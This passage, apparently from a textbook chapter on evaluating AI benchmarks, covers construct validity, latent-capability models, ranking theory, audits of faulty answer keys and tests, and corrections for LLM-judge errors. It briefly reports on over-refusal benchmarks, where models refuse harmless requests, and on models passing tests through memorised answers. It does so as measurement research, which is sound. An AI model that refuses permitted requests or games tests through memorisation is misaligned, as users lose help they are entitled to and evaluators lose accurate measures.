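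Developers mostly report accuracy anyway, and there is a case for doing so. Model B gave 15 stereotyped answers and Model A only 5, so a company worried about how often users will see a stereotype might reasonably prefer A. The reviewer can't say which measure is right until the authors specify whether "bias" means a leaning in the answers or the number of harmful ones.

#### The evidence from 53 models

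We can't tell from one item what happens across thousands, so the Stanford group and its collaborators ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the model rankings from the 48 benchmarks that produced usable ones. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They had reason to expect this beforehand, because an earlier study of a different set of results had also grouped BBQ with reasoning benchmarks.

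OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its correlation with other tests of over-refusal was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlation with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so the method does not make every safety benchmark look like a test of capability.

The published test compared BBQ with reasoning benchmarks, so its results support the claim that BBQ measures reasoning. They don't support the press reports that it measures reading comprehension, though that is a plausible interpretation of the gym item.

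The comparison also depends on the other bias benchmarks, which have their own faults. DecodingTrust-Fair, for example, asks a model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of attributes that includes race and gender. A model that knows more about real inequality may give more unequal answers and get a worse score. The study found that this benchmark's ranking of models correlates negatively with knowledge, and that this correlation is stronger than the one with bias. If the bias benchmarks disagree with each other this much, a weak correlation with them is only weak evidence against BBQ.

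The study gives a reviewer good grounds to reject the claim "our model scores 95% on BBQ and is therefore unbiased", but it doesn't show that BBQ contains no information about bias.

Benchmarks that measure different constructs can also agree because they share a format. BBQ's gender results resembled its race results more than they resembled another benchmark's gender results. When the team sorted benchmarks by format (multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge), a shared format predicted agreement about twice as well as a shared concept. When the team sorted them only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Two benchmarks scored by the same kind of judge may therefore agree because of the judge, so an author who cites their agreement as convergent evidence should show that it persists when the format changes.

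### Biology questions and laboratory work

When people use written biology questions to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work, they test the model alone and on paper, but their claim is about a person consulting the model at the bench. They still need evidence of ecological and predictive validity. A randomised laboratory trial can supply this evidence by randomly giving some novices access to a model and comparing how much of the work each group completes. Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind with 153 novices in February 2026.

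Suppose models score 90% on a benchmark's written questions, but novices who have a model do no better in the laboratory than novices who don't. This would show that a high score is not enough to establish practical help, at least for those novices, tasks and models. It wouldn't show that the benchmark mismeasures knowledge, because a novice may ask the wrong question or spoil the sample even if the model can describe the procedure correctly. We also couldn't conclude much about trained biologists, who know what to ask, or about later models.

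Suppose instead that the novices with a model do much better. That would be evidence that the model helps, but not that benchmark scores predict how much a model helps. Comparing one model with no model gives researchers only one benchmark score, so they need to test several models with different scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones help more.

A trial can also be too small to detect a real effect. If a trial splits 153 people evenly and half of the unaided group succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 16 percentage points. An increase in the success rate from 50% to 60% with the model's help could easily go undetected. If a trial of that size reports "no significant difference", a reviewer should check the range of effects consistent with the result before calling the benchmark's warning false.

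### Estimating hidden capabilities

Correlations between rankings are a crude measure. A more ambitious approach treats a capability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from many answers, as psychologists do with ability tests. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

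*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested whether two benchmarks measure the same thing by fitting the answers to each pair twice, once giving each AI model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. The paper then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers, using AUC, the chance that the fitted statistical model gives a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one.

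Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts. This makes sense because a model that refuses everything does well on one and badly on the other. For a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, the gain was only 0.011, smaller than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, the benchmarks can't support a developer's claim that a new model has improved "in reasoning rather than knowledge". The method assumes that each benchmark tests one ability, which is doubtful for many of them, so a bad result justifies a closer look but isn't conclusive.

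#### The problem of size

Larger models tend to be better at everything, so a statistical method meant to estimate a common ability may only measure their size. Ryan Kearns, who also co-wrote *Measuring what Matters*, addresses this problem in his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

In an invented example, one small model scores 40 on arithmetic and 50 on poetry, and another scores 50 on arithmetic and 40 on poetry. One large model scores 80 on arithmetic and 90 on poetry, and another scores 90 on arithmetic and 80 on poetry. Across all four models, the Pearson correlation between the two tests is 0.88, which suggests a single shared ability. Among models of the same size, the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at arithmetic is worse at poetry.

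Kearns compares two existing ways of inferring AI models' capabilities from their benchmark scores. Social scientists use latent factor models, in which a few hidden capabilities, plus measurement error, produce all the scores. These leave out the AI model's size, so the main "capability" they find is often a proxy for size. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from size or from a summary of other scores. These leave out measurement error, so they treat the quirks of particular benchmarks as if they reflected capability, and they predict performance on new benchmarks less accurately.

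His structured capabilities model combines the two. In simplified form:

capability = effect of size + whatever else distinguishes the model

score = weight × capability + measurement error

He fitted all three kinds of statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. His version fitted better than the latent factor model after he accounted for complexity, and the dominant factor that had acted as a proxy for language model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

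The method is useful to a reviewer because it can predict scores. If a capability estimated from five mathematics benchmarks predicts the score on a sixth, that is some evidence that the five have more in common than the label "mathematics". But the method requires the models' sizes, which developers of leading commercial models seldom disclose.

Kearns also hopes that combining many flawed benchmarks will average out their errors, but this works only if the errors are independent. If all the benchmarks use multiple choice, or have all leaked into training data, the shared fault will look like part of the capability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, acknowledges that no purely statistical procedure can establish what a benchmark measures, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the items.

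### Safety scores that follow general capability

Safety benchmarks have the same problem, with worse consequences. Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that many rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. A developer could therefore train a larger model without working on safety and still announce progress on it.

Two years later, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* extended the finding to more concepts and to individual items. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. One shared ability predicted answers to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it predicted answers to two capability benchmarks. The main findings held for models released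 before October 2024 and for later ones.

A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability, because some safe behaviour takes skill. For example, a model has to understand a request to recognise that it is dangerous. The authors also warn that safety concepts may have several parts that don't necessarily correlate with each other. If so, weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that they are badly built. The authors did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, and they leave this to future work.

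A reviewer can ask for a simple version of that correction. Suppose a new model scores 80 on an ethics benchmark and its predecessor scored 70. If the usual relation between capability and ethics scores predicts 79 for a model this capable, nine of the ten points came with general improvement, and the developer's safety work could account for only the remaining one.

### Moritz Hardt's defence of rankings

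The approach so far assumes that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and must be validated as one. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, starts from the fact that benchmarks drove decades of progress without any such validation. He presents his account in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the institute. He accepts the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including the ethical ones, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

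For nearly a decade, image recognition researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They repeatedly reused the same public test images, which statisticians had warned against. Accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but model rankings did. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets, and the ImageNet ranking largely agreed with the one on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures.

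Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter much less.

This is a serious objection to requiring every benchmark to define its construct. Someone choosing between two designs for an image classifier needed to know which would also perform better elsewhere, and they could learn that from ImageNet without a theory of vision or even correct labels on every picture. If its makers had waited for a validated concept of "seeing", the field might have lost years.

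The strongest reply is that many people who rely on benchmarks today aren't choosing between designs. A pharmacy wants to know how often a model will get a dose wrong, and a regulator wants to know if a model is dangerous. Neither can learn this from a ranking, because the top-ranked model can still be unsafe. For safety, even the rankings are in doubt, since benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

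Hardt doesn't think the old defence covers language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as considering AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. His essay attributes part of the change to training data. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same pictures, whereas nobody outside the company knows what a language model was trained on. A model may rank higher only because its training data included more material resembling the test, much as a weaker student can beat a stronger one by cramming.

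Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that differences in preparation don't determine the rankings. They find that this makes conflicting rankings more consistent. The method helps a researcher who wants to know which model has more potential, but it is less useful to a pharmacy that will use the model as released. Outsiders also can't retrain a model unless its developer lets them, and retraining could change the behaviour that a safety test is meant to examine.

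Hardt also worries about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first, for example when a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks.

| Model | Ranks with two models | Average | Ranks after C and D join | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
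| C | – | – | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| D | – | – | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

Model A leads until models C and D are added, and then model B leads, even though A's and B's answers haven't changed. A reviewer who reads that a model ranks first on such a leaderboard should ask for the results on each task and check whether the model still ranks first when the weakest models are left out.

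## Checking tasks, answer keys and tests for errors

A benchmark can suit the claim and still contain items that no model can get right. The dose benchmark's answer key had 12 wrong answers, which a reviewer could not have detected from the 85% score. To find such errors, a reviewer has to work through items by hand.

### Auditing a sample

The reviewer picks items with a random number generator, because the first 50 in a file may all come from one contributor or one topic. They solve each item and write down their reasoning before they look at the key and compare answers, because someone who sees the key first can easily talk themselves into agreeing with it.

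Some developers check answers while they build the benchmark. Scale AI's *Math* describes this process for GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems modelled on GSM8K. A separate group of annotators solved each problem without seeing the original answer, and the team discarded every problem where the two answers differed. Contributors to the mathematics benchmark in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to submit a full solution with each question, and several of them found a mistake in their own question while writing the solution. A reviewer can ask for these written solutions and, if there are none, should wonder why.

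When a reviewer's answer differs from the answer key, either could be wrong. The reviewer rechecks the work, consults a second person if still unsure, and then classifies the fault.

| Fault | Example from the dose benchmark | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The patient "weighs 70", with no unit | Two careful solvers reach different answers and can both defend them |
| Wrong answer in the key | The key has 50 mg where the dose is 500 mg | Independent solvers agree with each other but not with the key |
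| Unsolvable task | The dose depends on kidney function, which the item omits | Every solver asks for the same missing fact |
| Test that misjudges work | The script rejects "half a gram" for 500 mg, or accepts 500 g | A known right answer fails, or a known wrong one passes |

To find a bad test, the reviewer has to give the grader a correct answer in an unusual form and then a plausible wrong one, since solving the items won't expose the problem. On a coding benchmark, this means writing a second correct solution and an incomplete one and running the tests on both.

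Reviewers also need a rule for judging ambiguity, because a determined critic can find some in almost any question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which physicists re-examined apparent model errors, sensibly counts a missing assumption against the benchmark only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously from the problem.

### What a sample can show

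If 5% of a benchmark's items are bad, the chance that 30 random items include none of them is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A reviewer would need to sample 59 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 10% are bad, the chance that 30 random items include none falls to 4%. A clean sample of 30 is therefore decent evidence against an error rate of 10%, but not against one of 5%.

Suppose the reviewer finds 6 bad items in 50. The estimate is 12%, but another 50 items could easily have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample, is

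(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer checks 50 items and finds 6 bad ones (p = 0.12, n = 50), the 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) for the true share of bad items runs from about 6% to 24%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3% to 21%, and it fails when the reviewer finds no bad items, because the range shrinks to exactly 0%. Finding 24 bad items in 200 would narrow the Wilson interval to between 8% and 17%.

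A sample of fifty items may be enough. If a paper's claim rests on a two-point lead, an error rate of even 6% justifies asking for corrections. But the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for faults the reviewer misses. A reviewer who overlooks a third of the faults will find 6 when there are 9, and the interval will be calculated from 6.

### Looking where faults are likely

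Random sampling is the way to estimate an error rate, but it is an inefficient way to find as many bad items as possible. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to find them. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do better on any given item, so an item where they don't is suspect. The method flags the fifty most suspicious items for experts to read, and in the best case, 84% of them had real flaws. Many of the wrong answer keys came from misreading "constant rate" to mean that an asset lost a fixed amount of value each year, rather than a fixed percentage.

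*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used a simpler version. After 21 models had answered its 380 multiple-choice questions, experts reviewed the 20 that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. They removed 2 and sent 19 back for revision. Those 21 questions are over half of the 40 reviewed and 5.5% of the benchmark, but neither figure is the benchmark's error rate, because the 40 were chosen for their extreme scores and nobody re-reviewed the other 340.

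Checking only the items that models fail can miss mistakes that the models share with the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, ranging from 0.6% of a culture benchmark to 18.2% of a medical one. The audit started from items that strong models failed, so it could not detect defects in items where all the selected models' answers matched the key.

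### How bad items distort scores

Wrong answer keys limit the score a model can get. *Jais 3* puts that limit at about 96% for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam benchmark. Wrong keys also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 5% of items have wrong keys and every model fails all of them. Those items account for one in eight failures for a model that scores 60%, and five in eight for a model that scores 92%.

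Bad items can also put strong models in the wrong order. In this invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 60 have a wrong key.

| | Correct on the 940 sound items | Match the wrong key on the other 60 | Reported score | Truly correct on those 60 | Score with the key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 2 | 90.2% | 55 | 95.5% |
| Model B | 890 | 20 | 91.0% | 38 | 92.8% |

Correcting the answer key turns Model B's 0.8-point lead into a 2.7-point lead for Model A. B may have memorised the published answers, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. An audit of MMLU, cited in *Jais 3*, estimated that 6.49% of questions contain errors and found that accounting for them can change the rankings in the worst-affected subjects. But the revision of Humanity's Last Exam changed the gaps between models without changing their order.

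### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came out of an earlier audit that found faults in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 it published the 500 that passed. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty problems.

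OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they raised. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults in the tests or the description.

- In 35.5% (49 problems), the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. One problem asks for a tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.
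- In 18.8% (26 problems), the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often repaired the bug they had read about and failed on the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% (7 problems) had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them faulty. That is 59.4% of the audited problems and about 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard, and a faulty test can make a problem hard. O3 consistently passed the other 362, so their tests accept at least one solution each. Some of those tests could still be faulty in a way that makes a problem easy, by accepting incomplete repairs, but the audit didn't cover the easy problems.

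If the 82 tasks were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above 80.9%. But OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. To pass the test for one of these, a solution needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. When a model passes an unfair test, the reviewer should suspect contamination.

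### SWE-bench Pro

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 tasks and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed those 286. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

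The reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases that the agents had categorised. They differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the agents' review. Such faults are harder to notice because they don't cause any model to fail.

This audit screened every task, so the 27% and 34% describe the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. Both figures probably understate the problem, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter got no deeper review.

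A model can still pass a broken task. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes presumably came from lenient tests, and others from good guesses or memory. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 34% from the maximum score.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one outsider's audit of the whole set, which concluded that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. OpenAI's figures are much higher, but they include tasks with lenient tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures drop to about 23% and 25%. One forum post is thin evidence, but the person who wrote it doesn't sell a coding model.

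### FrontierMath

Solving FrontierMath problems blind is slow, because each one typically takes a specialist several hours. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a mistake in the answer key or checking script. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) repeated that estimate and added that the organisation then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

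In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. The 12 June entry in the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350, or 42% in total. Of the 50 hardest problems, 19 (38%) were corrected or removed.

The 7% and the 42% aren't quite comparable, since some corrections may have been small. The share that was flagged, a third, is closer to what the 7% was meant to count, and it is still almost five times as high.

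The low error estimate had already affected how people read the scores. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved at least once by at least one model, and guessed that unlimited further attempts would raise this to no more than 70%. Allowing for a cautious 10% error rate, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach. Since a third of the problems had fatal errors, some of those counted as out of reach may have had the wrong answer in the key. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts by the news aggregator backlist, reports that scores rose after the correction and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

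A small audit could have caught this. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a random sample of ten would include at least one flawed problem 98% of the time. But it is hard to find people who can solve all ten properly.

### Automated auditors

Language models can now do some of this checking. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which is for benchmarks where a program checks the work an agent produces. BenchGuard gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment, and asks it to look for contradictions between them. It also runs simple scripted checks. Each finding comes with a category, a severity, a confidence level and the supporting lines of code, and an expert decides whether it is right.

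In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers later confirmed. In one task, the instructions specify one data file, but the reference solution reads another. In another, the instructions require drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searches for ordinary drug names.

The team also tested it on 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently made revisions that addressed 24 issues, and five language models together found 20 of them (83.3%). Auditing all 50 tasks with the five models cost less than $15.

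In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues followed with Auto Benchmark Audit, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, which also handles plain question-and-answer benchmarks. One agent downloads a benchmark and arranges its files in a standard form. A second agent inspects each task and rates any fault as minor if an expert could work around it, or major if it makes the task unsolvable. It can work from the task files alone, but it finds more when it also reads records of models attempting the task.

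The team ran both tools using Claude Opus 4.6 and checked their findings against lists of known faults. Recall is the share of those faults that a tool finds.

| Benchmark | Tool | Known faults | Recall | Findings that match a known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| BixBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 24 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 24 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
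| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 12 | 83.3% | 40.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 12 | 83.3% | not given |

Wang and colleagues call the last column precision, which normally means the share of findings that are real. Tu and colleagues don't use the word for their version of this measure, because the lists of known faults are incomplete and an unmatched finding may be a real fault. True precision is therefore probably higher than the column shows. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers hadn't fixed, and fully confirmed 8. The ScienceAgentBench recall is less impressive than it looks, because BenchGuard was what originally found those 12 faults.

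A reviewer can use these tools to find possible faults, since checking 28 findings to confirm 14 or more is much quicker than solving every task. But a tool that misses a third of the known faults can't show that a benchmark is free of them.

#### The audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then ran their tool, using the newer Opus 4.7, on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It flagged major faults most often in safety and alignment (42.2%), medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%), and least often in coding (14.1%) and mathematics (13.2%).

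I would not quote 25.7% as the share of benchmark tasks that are broken.

This figure is the share that one tool flagged from the task files alone, and the table above shows that the tool's flags can be wrong and that it misses faults. The low rate in mathematics may partly reflect how hard it is to notice a wrong answer without solving the problem. For example, anyone who only read FrontierMath would have missed its errors.

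Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed some rankings. This doesn't prove the flags were right, because removing hard tasks also raises scores. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) makes a similar point about filtered benchmarks and suggests repairing the items and retesting every model.

Repairs also need checking. In an experiment from the same paper, language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more writing flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but an automated check found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions.

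A reviewer also cannot rely on a model to flag a bad question while answering it. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports on SOOHAK, which includes 99 deliberately flawed mathematics problems. No model identified even half of them as flawed. Auditing therefore has to be a separate task, with instructions to look for faults.

Audits can have bugs too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined tests that change a question's format to see whether the model's answer changes, and found cases where the software had left the question unchanged. In those cases, an unchanged answer looks like robustness even though the model saw the same question twice. A reviewer should compare a few of the altered questions with the originals before trusting an audit.

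### Tracing answers back to the rules

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules, such as tax law, to a case. They traced answers back to the source rules, ran the benchmarks' own programs, and gave the graders inputs whose correct result they already knew.

In RuleArena Tax, one step is to subtract one line of a tax form from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, so the line should be 0. The program that produced the answer key carried −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 answers.

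LegalBench has a tax task with 96 numerical cases, and its scoring script deletes decimal points. The script reads an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marks it wrong against a key of $259,487. When Xiao and Cai corrected the script and rescored the same responses, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

A correct final answer can also hide faulty working. In one DeonticBench case, a taxpayer should get a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The reference program counts the father twice and omits the taxpayer, so the total is still $4,000. The error does no harm if the benchmark checks only the final amount, but it matters to anyone who trains a model on the program.

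One of Xiao and Cai's checks needs no legal knowledge. They searched PolicyGuardBench for identical items with different answers and found 60 such groups in its stricter test set. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with at least 61 of the labels. Xiao and Cai don't say which labels are wrong, because the summaries shown to the model may have left out details that distinguished the cases.

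They picked benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, so their findings can't show how common errors are in benchmarks of this kind. They also rejected a correction they had considered for another benchmark, after a closer reading showed that the original answer was defensible.

### Faults that need a subject expert

A careful reader without special training can find duplicate items with conflicting answers, missing files and instructions that contradict the grading script. But it takes a programmer to find a test that requires a function name the instructions don't mention.

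Finding wrong answer keys in specialised fields usually takes an expert, and so does finding many ambiguities. A physicist can tell whether a missing assumption is standard in the field or leaves the problem open, and whether two formulas that look different are equivalent. A pharmacist can tell whether a dose in the key is wrong or merely unfamiliar. Checking FrontierMath problems may require a mathematician from the right branch of the subject.

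Experts miss errors too. Nine experts helped validate ScienceAgentBench over several rounds, and the 12 defects still got through. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well fill in its gaps without noticing. It therefore helps to pair the expert with an outsider who follows the instructions literally. In the dose benchmark, the pharmacist would spot the wrong dose, but the outsider might ask whether "70" means kilograms or pounds.

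## Checking how responses are scored

A grader can misapply a correct answer key, as the script in the dose benchmark did when it accepted 14 answers in grams instead of milligrams. To check for such errors, a reviewer marks a random sample of transcripts blind, as in an audit of the answer key, and compares the marks with the grader's. Different kinds of grader tend to make different errors.

### Matching text

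The strictest grader compares the response with the answer key character by character. It rejects "0.5 g" when the key has "500 mg", and it may reject "The dose is 500 mg" because of the extra words. A reviewer reading the transcripts sees right answers marked wrong, often many in the same format.

Before scoring, many benchmarks run a parser, a script that extracts the final answer from a longer response. The parser may assume a format that nobody told the model to use. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose parser assumes that the answer starts with "Answer:". They cite an earlier finding that such hidden assumptions lowered scores by 5.3%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues count a response that ignores the format as a genuine failure if the instructions stated it. That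 is fair if other software has to read the answers, but less so if the score is used to support a claim about mathematical knowledge.

A looser grader searches for the correct answer anywhere in the response. If the correct answer is 500 mg, it accepts "the dose is not 500 mg" and a response that offers 50, 500 and 5,000 mg. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an airline and a shop. An agent that printed the whole database would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks. In transcripts, the fault appears as passing responses that contain several candidate answers, so a reviewer has to read passes as well as failures.

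### How a judge's errors change a score

No script can grade a paragraph of advice on doses, so the company might use an LLM judge. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. The observed rate, the share of all responses that it accepts, is the sum of the two kinds of acceptance:

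observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems each give 1,000 responses, and 200 of each system's responses are correct.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correct responses accepted | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Observed rate | 22% | 30% |

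System B appears to be eight points better, although the two systems are equally accurate. This could happen if the judge marks more of B's wrong answers as correct because they are longer or sound more confident.

Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20% for A and (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 20% for B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

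With B's error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below 60% and understates any above it. It also shrinks real differences, so two systems with true rates of 20% and 80% would score 30% and 75%. A system that got nothing right would still score 15%, which is a particular problem when the judge is counting rare harmful responses.

#### How many labels the correction needs

The correction requires the judge's TPR and FPR on each system, so people have to label a random sample of each system's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must contain enough correct responses to estimate the TPR and enough incorrect ones to estimate the FPR. If the judge has graded so many responses that only the labels limit precision, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

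[(1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where t is the true rate, m₀ the number of incorrect responses in the labelled sample and m₁ the number of correct ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 100 labels for each system, about 20 of them on correct responses, the margin of error is ±5.5 points for A and ±9 for B, which is too wide to show that an eight-point gap is false. With 500 labels each, the margins fall to ±2.4 and ±4.0, and the margin on the difference is ±4.7, which is narrow enough to show this.

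But anyone with 500 human labels could just count how many responses people marked correct. The margin would then be ±3.5 for either system, so the judge improves the estimate for A and makes it worse for B. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None of the judges would have improved on the estimate from human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

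Ordinary error bars don't account for the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where those errors canceled out. The corrected intervals, based on 200 labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

#### Reusing one system's error rates

Measuring the judge's error rates only on A and applying them to B saves money on labels but can make the comparison less accurate. In the example, B's corrected rate would be (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 29%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 9.

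*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go with real models. Two LLM judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, Mistral Large as judge (points) | Gemma's estimated lead, Gemma 4 31B as judge (points) |
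|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
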